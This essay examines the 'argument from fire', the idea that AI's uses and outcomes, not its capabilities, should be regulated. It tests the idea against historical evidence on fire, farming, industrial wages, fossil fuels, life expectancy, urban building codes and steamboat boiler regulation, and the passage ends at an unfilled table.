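# Does the history of technology since fire support governing AI's outcomes rather than banning its capabilities?

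## The argument from fire and what it claims

The argument from fire applies the history of technology to the governance of artificial intelligence (AI). It starts from the claim that every powerful technology since the control of fire has both helped and harmed people. Societies mostly kept those technologies and made rules against the harm. Cities, for example, have fire codes rather than bans on fire. Advocates conclude that governments should likewise regulate what people use AI for and what it causes, but not ban what it can do.

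The main rival view is that some capabilities are too dangerous for anyone to build, at least for now. Proposals based on it range from short pauses to permanent bans. In 2023, for instance, an open letter called for a six-month pause in developing anything more advanced than GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released. Both camps appeal to history, often to the same episodes.

### Kurzweil, Gates and von Neumann

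Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist who was then a director of engineering at Google, said technology had been a double-edged sword from the beginning. Fire "kept us warm but burned down our houses", he told Lev-Ram (2017) in the interview *Why Futurist Ray Kurzweil Isn't Worried About Technology Stealing Your Job*. In the same answer he called biotechnology, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) and AI potentially existential risks, meaning risks to humanity's survival. But he still thought history showed that "we're being helped more than we're being hurt".

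Seven years later, in *The Promise and Peril of AI*, Kurzweil (2024) added that it is "very difficult to usefully restrict development of any fundamental AI capability", because the idea behind general intelligence is so broad. His example is an AI system that humans authorize to stop an incoming nuclear attack. A system general enough to do that could also launch an attack, and he sees no way to keep the first ability while removing the second. Rivalry adds to the difficulty, he argued, because few people would want their own side to observe a ban on autonomous weapons that hostile forces ignored. He recommends work on making AI systems safe, stronger human institutions, and regulation that is quickly revised to correct early mistakes.

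Bill Gates, the cofounder of Microsoft, used cars as an example in a blog post of July 2023. "We didn't ban cars", he wrote, as Pringle reported in *Bill Gates likens the rise of A.I. to nuclear weapons* (2023); people adopted speed limits, safety standards, licensing requirements and drunk-driving laws. In the same post, Gates opposed a pause in AI development, arguing that cybercriminals and would-be bioterrorists would not pause with everyone else. In *The risks of AI are real but manageable*, he says the best reason to believe that people can manage the risks is that "we have done it before".

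Gates's other precedent, nuclear nonproliferation, fits the argument less well. He credited the nonproliferation regime with preventing all-out nuclear war, but nonproliferation restricts who may have a dangerous capability at all. Together, cars and nuclear weapons support governing technology, but they don't yet make a case against limiting capabilities.

Gates, the best-known user of the car comparison, has since changed his mind about it. In August 2026 he published a much darker essay, *The choices we make about AI now are critical*. According to Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026), he now thinks earlier technological revolutions are a poor analogy for AI because they took generations and created new work for human minds, whereas AI can replace the mind's work itself. He sees "a very high chance of a net negative outcome" on the current course and would probably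 support a credible plan to slow AI down worldwide, though he does not expect one. In the interview behind The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026), he also called for mandatory reviews of any AI system that someone could use to make a pandemic pathogen. These positions do not amount to support for broad capability bans. His other proposals include taxing AI use and reserving some jobs for people.

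A more careful version of the argument is much older. The mathematician and computing pioneer John von Neumann (1955), in *Can we survive technology?*, wrote for readers who had just watched the United States and the Soviet Union build hydrogen bombs. He called technologies "always constructive and beneficial, directly or indirectly", and in the same breath said that their consequences tend to increase instability. The second half of his essay, which Fabius Maximus' *One of humanity's greatest minds shows us the 21st century* (2018) reprints, contains his case against prohibition. It has several parts:

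- Useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that no one can "separate the lions from the lambs". Governments that tried to keep military science apart from open science succeeded for perhaps five years at a time, and he expected any division into useful and harmful subjects to dissolve within a decade.
- A ban would have to hold everywhere, because the military value of the forbidden technique rewards whoever breaks the ban. An authority able to enforce it worldwide could exist only if nations had already settled the conflicts that made the ban necessary.
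- Prohibition runs against the whole outlook of industrial civilization. He thought people would accept it only after the disasters they feared had already happened.

Von Neumann, though, argued that the industrial revolution had been tolerable partly because new territory and larger political units absorbed the tensions that each technology created. By 1955 the effects of technology had reached the size of the earth, and that safety margin was running out. He preferred to eliminate war, but doubted that this would happen soon and fell back on "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". Neither remedy was a set of rules for how technology could be used. He ended by offering the hope that humanity had come through similar tests before.

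### Joy's opposite conclusion

Bill Joy, a cofounder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, also saw that technology can both help and harm, but he reached the opposite conclusion. In a 2000 article in the magazine *Wired*, he called for "relinquishment", which meant giving up the development of technologies that are too dangerous, even where that limits the pursuit of certain knowledge. He was concerned with genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, and self-replication worried him most. A bomb explodes once, but an engineered organism or a machine that copies itself can keep spreading after its maker has lost control of it. Making one also requires no uranium mine or enrichment plant. Joy thought that knowledge alone might become enough for mass destruction, which would put it within reach of small groups.

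Joy also had a historical precedent. The United States abandoned its biological weapons program without waiting for other countries, and treaties followed against biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993. Joy conceded that compliance would be much harder to check for technologies that companies develop for profit and whose civilian and military uses are hard to separate. Von Neumann gave up on bans because of nearly the same objection, but Joy called for inspection on an unprecedented scale, with some loss of privacy and trade secrets.

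Kurzweil's reply, *Promise and Peril* (2000), rejected only part of Joy's argument, although it is often remembered as a flat rejection. He agreed that the dangers were real and said he had helped to bring them to Joy's attention. But he argued that abandoning a whole field such as nanotechnology would drive the work underground, give the least responsible people a monopoly on deadly expertise, and deny treatments to people with cancer. He accepted what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a guideline from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, under which engineers would not develop physical entities able to replicate themselves in a natural environment. He and Joy disagreed about how wide a prohibition should be, but neither held that every capability should be open to everyone.

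### Five premises and a conclusion

No single author states the argument in full. Put together from its advocates' versions, it looks like this:

1. Powerful technologies are dual use: they can serve both beneficial and harmful ends.
2. Their benefits have exceeded their harms.
3. Societies reduced the harms by governing how people used the technologies and what resulted.
4. Bans on the technologies themselves failed, or cost more than they saved.
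5. AI resembles these earlier technologies in the ways that matter.

Therefore governments should govern AI's outcomes and should not ban its capabilities.

Premises 2, 3 and 4 are claims about the past, so historical evidence can support or undermine them. Premise 5 applies that history to a new case, and someone who accepts all of the history can still reject the premise, as Gates now does about jobs. The physicist Max Tegmark also challenges this premise, objecting that learning from mistakes is not a strategy for a technology whose first large mistake could be the last.

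The argument reasons from past cases to a new one, so true premises would make its conclusion probable, not certain. The conclusion has a weak form and a strong form. The weak form is a presumption in favor of regulating use and results first and banning a capability only for special reasons. The strong form rules out all capability bans, and the slogan "regulate use, not development" is closer to this form. Kurzweil accepts fine-grained bans, so his position fits the weak form. The distinction matters in practice because one well-documented ban that worked would refute the strong form but not the weak one.

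### Four kinds of rule

Much depends on what counts as governing outcomes. Rules on technology differ in what sets them off.

| Kind of rule | What sets it off | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome rule | Harm done, or a measured result | A driver who injures a pedestrian must pay for the injury |
| Use rule | A particular use of a technology that remains legal | No one may drive while drunk |
| Design rule | The way a maker builds the technology | Every new car must have seat belts |
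| Capability ban | Making or possessing something with a given ability, whatever the purpose | No one may build a machine that can copy itself in the natural environment |

The last example is the Foresight guideline turned into a law. As Kurzweil described it, it was a matter of professional ethics.

Licensing lies between these kinds. A licence forbids an activity by default and then permits it to people who meet certain conditions. How close it comes to a capability ban depends on what it covers and how hard it is to get. A driving licence covers use, and most adults can get one. A licence to enrich uranium covers an ability, and a government that grants it to almost nobody has come close to banning that ability. The mandatory reviews that Gates proposed in 2026 also fall in between. An AI system's abilities would trigger the review, and the result would presumably decide whether and how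 its maker could release it.

Of the car rules Gates lists, speed limits and drunk-driving laws are use rules, safety standards are largely design rules, and licensing falls in between. None is strictly an outcome rule, although drivers and carmakers also face liability, the legal duty to pay for harm they cause. Taken at face value, the precedent favours a mix of rules, including some on how manufacturers build the machine. It therefore does not support the people who cite cars to oppose any regulation of AI development.

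The line between a design rule and a capability ban can be thin. Suppose a government wants to stop people from driving faster than 160 kilometres an hour. A speed limit is a use rule, and requiring a device that cuts the engine at that speed is a design rule. A law against making cars that can exceed that speed is a capability ban, but it would put much the same cars on the road as the device would. The label depends on whether one thinks of the technology as "cars" or as "very fast cars". Similarly, a law that no chatbot may be able to design a pathogen is a design rule for chatbots and a capability ban on pathogen-designing software. It is more informative to ask how much of the technology's legitimate use the rule would still allow.

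### What "dual use" means and how little it settles

The term "dual use" has two senses, and writers on AI switch between them. In the broad sense, a dual-use technology can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. In export law, the term is narrower and covers only goods with both civilian and military applications. Image intensifiers, a standard example, let film crews record elephants at night and soldiers fight in the dark. The United States allows its citizens to buy them but restricts their sale abroad.

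The two senses often overlap. In Kurzweil's 2024 example, which fits both, a drone that brings medicine to a cut-off hospital could later carry an explosive to the same building. But using software to imitate a relative's voice and defraud pensioners is harmful without being military, and a military use such as field surgery is not harmful. A 2023 American executive order, since revoked, added to the confusion by using "dual-use foundation models" for AI models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, which emphasizes the harmful uses. Premise 1 requires only the broad sense.

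In that sense premise 1 is hard to dispute, and people have used it to support very different policies. Von Neumann inferred that prohibition was hopeless, while Joy inferred that people should give up some technologies. Kurzweil agreed with a passage arguing that people can't keep the good parts of technology and discard the bad, which he had quoted from Ted Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, who wanted to renounce modern technology altogether. Quillette's *The Innovation Trap*, an essay on AI, uses the fire example and treats a global AI ban as probably unenforceable, as Kurzweil might, but it concludes that technological progress is likely to outrun human control. Gates kept the premise when he changed his mind, but now used it as a warning. In 2026 he wrote of AI and biology that "the positive capabilities are hard to separate from the dangerous ones" (quoted in Pringle,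 *Bill Gates fears world leaders are unprepared for 3 major AI risks*, 2026).

The reason so many conclusions are compatible with it is that being dual use does not fix the ratio of good to harm. A little algebra makes the gap visible. Write B for a technology's total benefit and H for its total harm. Premise 1 amounts to the claim that both are greater than zero. Now suppose that rules on use would remove a share r of the harm at no cost in benefit, while a ban would remove a share h of the harm and a share b of the benefit. Under the rules, people are left with B − (1 − r)H. Under the ban, they are left with (1 − b)B − (1 − h)H. The rules do better when

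bB > (h − r)H,

or in words, when the benefit that the ban would destroy is larger than the extra harm that it would prevent.

For some technologies, a ban is clearly worse than governing outcomes. Kurzweil estimated in 2000 that the damage from computer viruses was much less than a tenth of one percent of the benefit of computers and networks. He gave no calculation, but if he was right, even a perfect ban on computers, compared with rules that achieved nothing, would destroy more than a thousand times as much benefit as the harm it prevented.

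Suppose instead that a technology's harm is twice its benefit, B, and that a ban would remove 90 percent of each. If rules on use can remove half of the harm, the ban would destroy 0.9B of benefit to prevent an extra 0.8B of harm, so the rules are narrowly better. If the rules can remove only 40 percent, the ban would prevent an extra 1.0B of harm and is the better choice. The technology is dual use in both cases, and the result differs only because the rules are less effective in the second.

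Premise 2 concerns the size of B relative to H, premise 3 concerns r, and premise 4 concerns b and h. Kurzweil's warning about driving research underground implies that a broad ban has a large b and a small h, because scrupulous researchers stop while dangerous ones continue. Premise 5 assumes that the past values of these quantities hold for AI. The formula leaves out much, including the benefits that use rules themselves can prevent and who gets the benefits and suffers the harms. H also has to include harms that have not happened yet, weighted by their probability, and nobody can read those directly from a historical record.

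### Whether technology is neutral

Von Neumann went further than premise 1. He wrote that technology is "neutral all through", a means of control that anyone can apply to any purpose. Neutrality is a stronger claim than dual use, because a dual-use technology could serve both good and bad ends while making one kind much easier to achieve.

The historian Melvin Kranzberg is one of two scholars usually cited against the idea that technology is neutral. His first "law" of technology, stated in the 1980s, is that technology is neither good nor bad, nor is it neutral. He meant that a technology interacts with its surroundings and has effects beyond what its adopters intend, so the same invention can have different results in different places. One of his examples was the insecticide DDT, which rich countries turned against because it harmed wildlife, while India relied on it to suppress malaria.

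Langdon Winner, a political theorist, argued in his 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* that some technologies settle a social question through their design, whatever their users intend. The mechanical tomato harvester in California was so expensive, and suited large farms so much better than small ones, that it drove many small growers out of business, though nobody had built it for that purpose. Winner thought that other technologies more or less require a particular political arrangement. His clearest example was the atomic bomb, because a country that has one needs a secretive and strictly hierarchical chain of command to control it, even if the country never uses the weapon.

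Premise 1 survives both criticisms, since neither Kranzberg nor Winner denied that technologies can help and harm. The criticisms do affect the choice of rule. If Kranzberg is right that effects depend on the setting, a uniform ban will often be too blunt, and rules fitted to particular uses and places look better. DDT is a fair example. If Winner is right, some consequences come from the machine itself. Rules about use can't prevent those consequences, because no user has misused anything. Liability struggles for much the same reason, as the small tomato growers had nobody to sue. For technologies of that kind, the decisions that matter are how to design them and whether to adopt them at all.

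## Measurements of what technology has given and taken

The second premise in the argument from fire is that technology's benefits have exceeded its harms. Researchers have measured some of these benefits and harms, but seldom in the same units. They usually measure harms by counting deaths, and benefits by studying bones, wages and life spans, which also reflect other changes at the time.

### Fire

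Archaeologists distinguish between using fire, controlling it and making it, and hundreds of thousands of years separate the earliest evidence for each. The best early evidence of use comes from Wonderwerk Cave in South Africa, where decayed owl pellets full of small bones once covered the floor. In *New evidence for Early Pleistocene use of fire at Wonderwerk Cave*, Marin-Monfort, Shaw and colleagues (2026) shone blue light on these bones and viewed them through a red filter, under which only burnt bone glows. In a layer between 1.79 and 1.07 million years old, all 32 of the white and grey bones they tested glowed, and infrared spectroscopy also indicated burning in every case. Wildfires do not reach that far into a deep cave, so someone probably carried the fire in from a natural blaze and kept it going for a while. The earliest signs of control are hearths in Israel, about 800,000 years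 old, that people used repeatedly.

Fire-making came later still. *Earliest fire-making dating back 400,000 years unearthed in Suffolk, England* (Davis) describes two small pieces of pyrite that excavators found near ancient campfires at Barnham. Pyrite sparks when struck against flint, and it does not occur naturally in that landscape.

We are less certain about what fire did for these people than about when they had it. The obvious benefits are warmth, light and protection from predators. The primatologist Richard Wrangham and others have argued for a much larger one, that cooking made food so easy to digest that human guts could shrink and brains could grow. Carmody, Dannemann and colleagues (2016), in *Genetic Evidence of Human Adaptation to a Cooked Diet*, tested part of this idea by feeding 24 mice either beef or sweet potato, raw or cooked, for five days. Cooking changed the activity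 of certain genes in the mice's livers. Some of those genes also behave differently in humans than in other primates, and this shared set showed more signs of natural selection in humans than chance would produce. The human genetic changes predate the split between modern humans and Neanderthals, which suggests that adaptation to cooked food began at least 275,000 years ago.

That is still far too late to explain why brains began to grow about two million years ago. *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking* (2016) makes this objection, rating the evidence for fire at every listed site older than 1.2 million years as very weak. It also reports that mice fed raw and cooked meat changed weight similarly. If the older Wonderwerk layer dates from near the start of its range, as Marin-Monfort and colleagues think likely, the gap between fire and the start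 of brain growth nearly disappears, though a fire in one cave doesn't establish daily cooking.

Ben-Dor and Barkai (2025), in *A bioenergetic approach favors the preservation and protection of prey, not cooking*, think fire's first benefit was preserving and protecting meat rather than cooking it. They estimate that hunting large animals brought in about 16,000 calories per hour of work, and that cooking the meat would have added only about 1,200, too little to make up for the work of tending a fire. But a hippopotamus could feed 25 people for 22 days if they kept it from rotting and kept other predators away. Smoke and flames help with both. The hunting estimate is rough because it rests on only eight records of hunters with bows and spears.

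Fire's present toll is easier to measure. According to the World Health Organization (WHO), about 2.1 billion people still cook with kerosene, coal, wood, dung or crop waste on open fires and inefficient stoves. The smoke killed an estimated 2.9 million people in 2021, including more than 309,000 children under five. *Global trends in thermal burn burden, 1990–2021* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) quotes a WHO estimate of about 180,000 deaths a year from burns. *Burns*, a page from WHO's Eastern Mediterranean office (EMRO), gives an older figure of over 195,000 for fire-related burns alone. By the newer estimate, smoke kills roughly sixteen times as many people as burns do. Fire codes address Kurzweil's example of fire's harm, a burning house, but do little about smoke from cooking.

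Cleaner fuels address the harm from polluting stoves and fuels, and WHO's list of them includes natural gas and liquefied petroleum gas. Fossil fuels are therefore part of the remedy for harm done by a much older technology, which makes it hard to count the harms and benefits of each separately. Progress is slow. DevelopmentAid's *New SDG data shows stalled progress on air pollution and health* (2026), a repost of a WHO release, reports that about 2 billion people still relied on polluting stoves and fuels in 2024. In sub-Saharan Africa, about 970 million people lack clean cooking, and that number may reach a billion by 2027.

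Cuddihy, Li and colleagues (2026) propose in *Burn Selection* that burns killed enough of our ancestors to affect human evolution, though nobody can count those deaths. They identified 94 genes that respond to burns in both human and rat skin, and found signs of positive selection in the human line in at least nine, or about 10 percent, compared with 2 to 5 percent of genes generally. However, several of the nine also help to fight infection, which is another possible reason for their selection.

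Hardly anyone would argue that people should have done without fire, because so much else depends on it, including metal, pottery and life in cold climates. No one has a figure for fire's benefit to compare with the 2.9 million deaths, but this judgment doesn't require one.

### Farming

Farming is harder to judge, because for a very long time it seems to have made people more numerous and less healthy. *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming* (Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock, 2016) used limb bone measurements to estimate the height and weight of 407 adults who lived in Central and Southeast Europe between about 7100 BC and AD 850. Adult height partly reflects food and disease in childhood, so it is a rough record of living conditions. The first farmers were significantly shorter and lighter than the foragers before them and the farmers after them,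 and recovery took thousands of years. One weakness is that all 52 foragers came from two settlements on the Danube, where an unusually reliable supply of fish may have made them better fed than most foragers.

Other regions mostly show the same decline. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites a systematic review that found falling height in 14 analyses from several continents, although height held steady or rose in some places. Illness or hunger in childhood leaves defects in tooth enamel. *Stress indicators in past Mesopotamian populations from the Hamrin Basin* cites earlier research that found the frequency of these defects in the Nile Basin rose from about 40 percent to 70 percent when farming began. Archaeologists also rely on small pits in the skull, which are harder to interpret because doctors rarely look for them. *Childhood skeletal lesions common in prehistory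 are present in living forager-farmers* (2025) found that these pits predicted markers of immune function in living adults, which offers some support for reading them as signs of poor health.

Farming may not have caused the whole decline in height. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* covers 383 skeletons from the central Mediterranean over 30,000 years. Height was already falling there before farming arrived. It fell faster from about 9,000 years ago and reached its lowest point about 6,500 years ago. *Dairying and the evolution and consequences of lactase persistence in humans* also places the start of the decline before agriculture in many regions. A simple comparison of the last foragers with the first farmers would miss this earlier trend and attribute the whole decline to farming.

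People in the Mediterranean became shorter as the population grew. One explanation is that farming allowed women to have children closer together, so more energy went into reproduction and less into bodily growth. Denser settlement also helped disease to spread. *Repeated plague infections across six generations of Neolithic Farmers* links larger, more permanent settlements to plague, which may have contributed to a population collapse in northern Europe about 5,000 years ago, though researchers still dispute the cause.

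Whether farming's benefits exceeded its harms therefore depends on what we count as a benefit. If a larger population is good in itself, they did almost from the start, but if the measure is how an ordinary person lived, early farmers bore the harms and their distant descendants got the gains. Premise 2 looks true of farming today, but someone judging it a thousand years after the first harvests might well have concluded that it was false.

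### Industrial wages

The steam engine and the factory benefited people sooner than farming did, but many British workers still waited most of a lifetime to gain from them. The economic historian Robert Allen named the delay "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845. In *Engels' Pause* (2009), Allen combined estimates of British output, wages, profits and capital from 1760 to 1913. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose 46 percent and real wages (wages adjusted for prices) rose only 12 percent, while the rate of profit doubled. From 1840 to 1900, wages grew faster than output, by 123 percent compared with 90 percent. Economic historians dispute the size of the lag because it depends on how they measure the prices workers paid. Gregory Clark, for example, found larger wage gains in the early decades.

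Wages also don't measure living conditions in the new cities. The historians Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney (1998) estimated that life expectancy in Britain's largest provincial cities fell to about 30 years in the 1830s and 1840s, when the national figure was about 41. A worker who moved to Manchester for higher pay might have lived a shorter life as a result.

Allen argues that the gains spread when they did mostly because of capital. New machines required heavy investment, funded largely from profits, and wages caught up once enough capital had accumulated. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson give a more political explanation in *Power and Progress* (2023). They argue that higher productivity raises wages only if employers need more workers and workers have enough power to claim a share. The early textile machines mostly replaced skilled artisans. Railways and later industries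 created many new kinds of work, and over the same decades British workers gained the right to unionize and, in stages, the vote.

The evidence cannot fully separate these explanations, because capital, new jobs and political reform all arrived within a few decades of each other. Which explanation is right matters for the argument from fire. If Allen is right, much of the benefit would have come with time. If Acemoglu and Johnson are right, the benefits that people now credit to the machines also depended on a long fight over who would receive them, and premise 2 would look much weaker if that fight had ended differently.

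None of these wage series includes the people who grew the cotton. The cotton gin, patented in 1794, made it far cheaper to separate cotton fibre from seed, and American planters responded by expanding slavery. The US census counted about 700,000 enslaved people in 1790 and almost 4 million in 1860. British mills turned much of the cotton into cheap cloth, which appears in the price data as a benefit to consumers.

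### Fossil fuels

Fossil fuels supply roughly four-fifths of the world's energy. Manufacturers also use natural gas and coal to make most nitrogen fertilizer, which feeds about half of humanity, according to a 2008 estimate by Jan Willem Erisman and colleagues. The benefit is enormous, and abruptly ending fossil fuel use would be a catastrophe.

The harm is large too, and estimates vary widely. The annual assessment *State of Global Air 2025* attributes 7.9 million deaths in 2023 to air pollution of all kinds, including 4.9 million from fine particles outdoors and 2.8 million from household smoke. WHO gives 6.6 million for 2021. Those totals include deaths from dust, farm emissions and wood smoke. For fossil fuels alone, Erin McDuffie and colleagues (2021) estimate about 1 million deaths a year, while Karn Vohra and colleagues (2021) estimate 8.7 million. Much of the gap comes from different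 assumptions about how deadly the particles are at a given concentration.

A fairer comparison divides the deaths by the energy supplied. Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson did this for European electricity in *Electricity generation and health* (2007). For each terawatt-hour, roughly what 150,000 Europeans use in a year, they estimated about 25 deaths from coal pollution, about 3 from gas and fewer than 0.1 from nuclear power. All three supply the same product, so most of the harm from coal was not necessary for producing electricity. A country with an alternative to coal can get most of the same benefit with a fraction of the deaths.

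These figures leave out warming. The World Meteorological Organization put the global average temperature in 2024 at about 1.55 °C above its level in 1850–1900, and burning fossil fuels is the main cause. Some of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so part of the harm from coal burned in 1900 will fall on people not yet born. Nobody can yet total the benefits and harms of fossil fuels. A calculation made in 1950 would have looked much more favourable because it would have missed nearly all of this harm.

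### Child deaths, life expectancy and war

The strongest evidence for premise 2 is how much longer people now live.

| Worldwide | About 1800 | 1950 | 2000 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths before age five, per 1,000 births | about 430 | over 200 | 76.7 | 37.4 |
| Life expectancy at birth, in years | about 29 | about 46 | about 66 | about 73 |

The Gapminder Foundation reconstructed the 1800 figures for child deaths, and the historian James Riley reconstructed those for life expectancy, both from the few countries with early records. The later life expectancy figures are United Nations estimates. The child mortality rates for 2000 and 2024 appear in the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026).

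The gains are also recent. Anthony Volk and Jeremy Atkinson (2013) gathered death rates from dozens of hunter-gatherer and historical societies and found that close to half of all children died before adulthood in both groups. In these data, that share barely changed with farming, metalworking, the sailing ship or the printing press. The data support premise 2 for the technologies of the past two centuries taken together, but provide little evidence about those of the preceding ten thousand years.

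Progress has since slowed. The UN Statistics Division reports that child mortality fell by 3.9 percent a year between 2000 and 2015 but by only 1.5 percent a year from 2015 to 2024. Rates also differ widely between regions. In sub-Saharan Africa, 71.6 of every 1,000 children die before age five, almost twice the world rate. Gains can also reverse. WHO's *World health statistics 2026* (2026) estimates that COVID-19 and its disruptions caused 22.1 million more deaths than expected from 2020 to 2023. At its peak, the pandemic reversed nearly a decade of progress in life expectancy, which in 2023 was still slightly below its 2019 level.

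Deaths in war have changed much less steadily. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker reported that the worldwide rate of deaths in wars between and within states fell from almost 300 per 100,000 people a year during the Second World War to almost 30 during the Korean War and less than 1 in the early 2000s. The rate has since risen. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, which compiles deaths from news and other reports, counted about 129,000 battle-related deaths in 2024, or about 1.6 per 100,000 people. It also counted 61 conflicts involving a state, the most in any year since its records began in 1946. Counts of battle deaths leave out most people who die of hunger or disease because of a war.

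The war series is hard to interpret as evidence about technology. Weapons became far more destructive even as fewer people died from them. Some scholars attribute the decline to nuclear deterrence, and others to trade, democracy or international institutions. A few very large wars also account for most of the deaths, so one more could reverse the trend.

### Crediting the gains to technology

Even the fall in child mortality had causes besides technology. The demographer Samuel Preston compared income and life expectancy across countries in *The Changing Relation between Mortality and Level of Economic Development* (1975). At the same level of income, people lived longer in the 1960s than in the 1930s. He concluded that rising national income explained only 10 to 25 percent of the gain in life expectancy between those decades. The other causes included technologies such as vaccines and insecticides,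 ways of organizing people such as public health campaigns, and a better understanding of disease.

Narrower questions have also been hard to answer. David Cutler and Grant Miller (2005) studied 13 American cities that began to filter and chlorinate their water at different times in the early twentieth century. They estimated that clean water accounted for nearly half of the fall in total mortality in major cities, and the result became a standard example of what a technology can do. Mark Anderson, Kerwin Charles and Daniel Rees (2022) reexamined the question with 25 cities and more kinds of public health measures, and found that none of the measures contributed substantially to the decline. Estimates for something as diffuse as the steam engine deserve much less confidence, since these studies had a known technology, recorded start dates and many cities to compare.

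A technology's benefit also depends on what people would have used without it. In *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964), the economist Robert Fogel estimated the cost of shipping American freight in 1890 by canal, river and wagon. He concluded that the railways saved less than 5 percent of national income, though they had seemed indispensable. Later economists have found larger effects with other methods, but they also had to construct a hypothetical America without railways. By the same reasoning, a ban destroys a technology's advantage over the next best option, which can be much smaller than its total benefit.

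The long series also measure all technologies together, so the average can rise even if some did far more harm than good. Machine-made cigarettes killed about 100 million people in the twentieth century, by WHO's estimate, while life expectancy more than doubled. Lung cancer takes decades to develop, so smoking was a mass habit well before doctors proved that cigarettes caused the disease. About 1.2 billion people still use tobacco, according to the UN Statistics Division. Better cause-of-death records would help expose such harms earlier, but WHO calculates that only about 12 million of the 61 million deaths in 2023 have meaningful information on their cause.

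None of these series can measure how bad the worst case might have been. If the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had a one in three chance of ending in nuclear war, the figures for child mortality and life expectancy since then would look the same as if the chance had been one in a million, because the war did not happen.

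## Histories of dangerous technologies that were kept and regulated

Histories of single technologies help test the third premise of the argument from fire, that rules on use and results reduced the harm. The rules have dates, and historians can sometimes count the deaths before and after them, whereas world averages can't show whether rules made any particular technology safer. City fires, steamboat boilers, cars and airliners all became much less dangerous while people kept building, driving and flying, so they are good cases for the premise, and much better ones than leaded petrol.

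### Urban fire

Chew and Kellaway (1973), in *London Assize of Nuisance, 1301-1431*, count perhaps five major fires in medieval London in less than 150 years. The city's first building rules are traditionally dated to 1189, more than half a century after a fire in 1135 destroyed much of the city. Their stated aim was to settle boundary disputes between neighbours, not to prevent fires, according to the opening of the text in British History Online's *Assize of buildings (Richard I)*.

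The rules required stone for the walls between houses, but according to Elfinspell, a website of historical texts, they had little immediate effect on how Londoners built. Thatchinginfo's *Thatching in The City of London* adds that the rules ordered the removal of thatched roofs but also required each alderman to supply an iron hook for pulling burning thatch off houses, apparently because nobody expected the thatch to be gone soon. Thatchinginfo says the city banned all new thatched buildings after another great fire in 1212. Smith, who studied London's early roofing tiles, describes the 1212 measure as only a recommendation and dates the first firm rule, which allowed only tiles or shingles, to 1245, 110 years after the fire of 1135.

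Most walls in London were still timber in 1666, when the Great Fire destroyed about 13,200 houses. Within months, Parliament passed a statute that *The Origin of Building Control in London* identifies as the first act of Parliament to regulate building there. It required brick or stone for outside walls, set their thickness for each class of house, and had surveyors check compliance. Early Stuart kings had already ordered Londoners to build in brick, with little success.

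Insurance followed in the 1680s, when Nicholas Barbon, a speculative builder, started a fire office that charged twice as much to insure a timber house as a brick one. Insurance pays out after a fire, but Barbon's prices also gave owners a reason to build in brick. Insurers ran London's fire brigades until the 1860s.

No one kept a usable count of fire deaths, so nobody can say how many lives any of this saved, and the best evidence is indirect. The economic historians Lionel Frost and Eric Jones (1989) described a "fire gap" that opened in the nineteenth century, when cities kept growing but great fires did not increase with them. They attributed much of this gap to brick and other materials that burn less easily. Richer owners might have chosen brick without a law, though London's experience before 1666 suggests that many would have been slow to do so.

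Modern codes grew in a similar way. In 1911 a fire at the Triangle shirtwaist factory in New York killed 146 workers, many of them behind a locked door, and the state then passed rules on exits, alarms and sprinklers. American fire deaths fell from about 7,400 in 1977 to about 3,700 in 2023 while the population grew by half, although the decline in smoking explains part of the drop. Flammable materials remained a problem. In 2017 combustible cladding helped spread the fire that killed 72 people in London's Grenfell Tower. The government banned such cladding on new tall blocks of flats the next year, 27 years after a cladding fire at another English tower block had shown the danger.

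### Steamboat boilers

Steamboats were the first technology that the United States government regulated for safety, and the evidence is unusually good. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) combines lists of explosions on the western rivers, mainly the Mississippi and its tributaries, with estimates of how far passengers and crew travelled each year. It also quotes an older estimate that explosions killed about 3,270 people across the country between 1816 and 1848.

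After a boiler explosion killed 13 people in New York harbor in 1824, a House bill called for an inquiry into banning high-pressure boilers, but the bill failed. Its failure was probably fortunate. The western boats depended on high-pressure engines, and Langlois and colleagues note that low-pressure boilers had injured more people up to the early 1830s, though that count doesn't adjust for how many boats used each kind. A ban would have removed a very useful machine and left a dangerous one in service, as advocates of the argument from fire would predict.

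Several states passed inspection laws instead, starting with Alabama in 1826. These laws achieved almost nothing because the boats traveled across state lines, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. In 1830 an explosion near Memphis killed about 60 people, and the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to find out why boilers burst. Its researchers blew up test boilers in a quarry. They disproved a popular theory that water in a boiler broke down into explosive hydrogen, but only 500 copies of their report were printed separately. Most people working on the rivers did not see the results until a new report summarized them in 1849.

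The U.S. Congress passed the first federal steamboat law in 1838, three months after an explosion near Cincinnati killed 151 people. The law partly governed outcomes. An explosion counted as evidence of the owner's negligence unless the owner could show otherwise, and crew members whose negligence killed someone could face manslaughter charges. The law also required inspections by people with no stake in making engines or boilers, but it set no criteria for passing. The inspector's only income from the job was the five dollars owners paid for each visit. Few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little money to be worth suing. Prosecutors did use the manslaughter clause, and in 1853 the Circuit Court for southern New York held in *United States v. Farnham* that they did not have to prove wilful misconduct by a captain.

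The 1852 law created a federal inspection service. Once a year, inspectors had to fill each boiler with water and pump it up to one and a half times its working pressure, so that a weak boiler would leak or crack without scalding anyone. The law also capped working pressure, required safety valves, including one locked against tampering by the crew, and let inspectors license engineers and pilots. At the owners' urging, Congress dropped the provision that treated an explosion as evidence of negligence. The second law therefore weakened the outcome rule while adding design rules, tests and licences.

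| Western rivers, yearly average | Explosions per 100 million person-miles | Deaths per 100 million person-miles |
|---|---|---|
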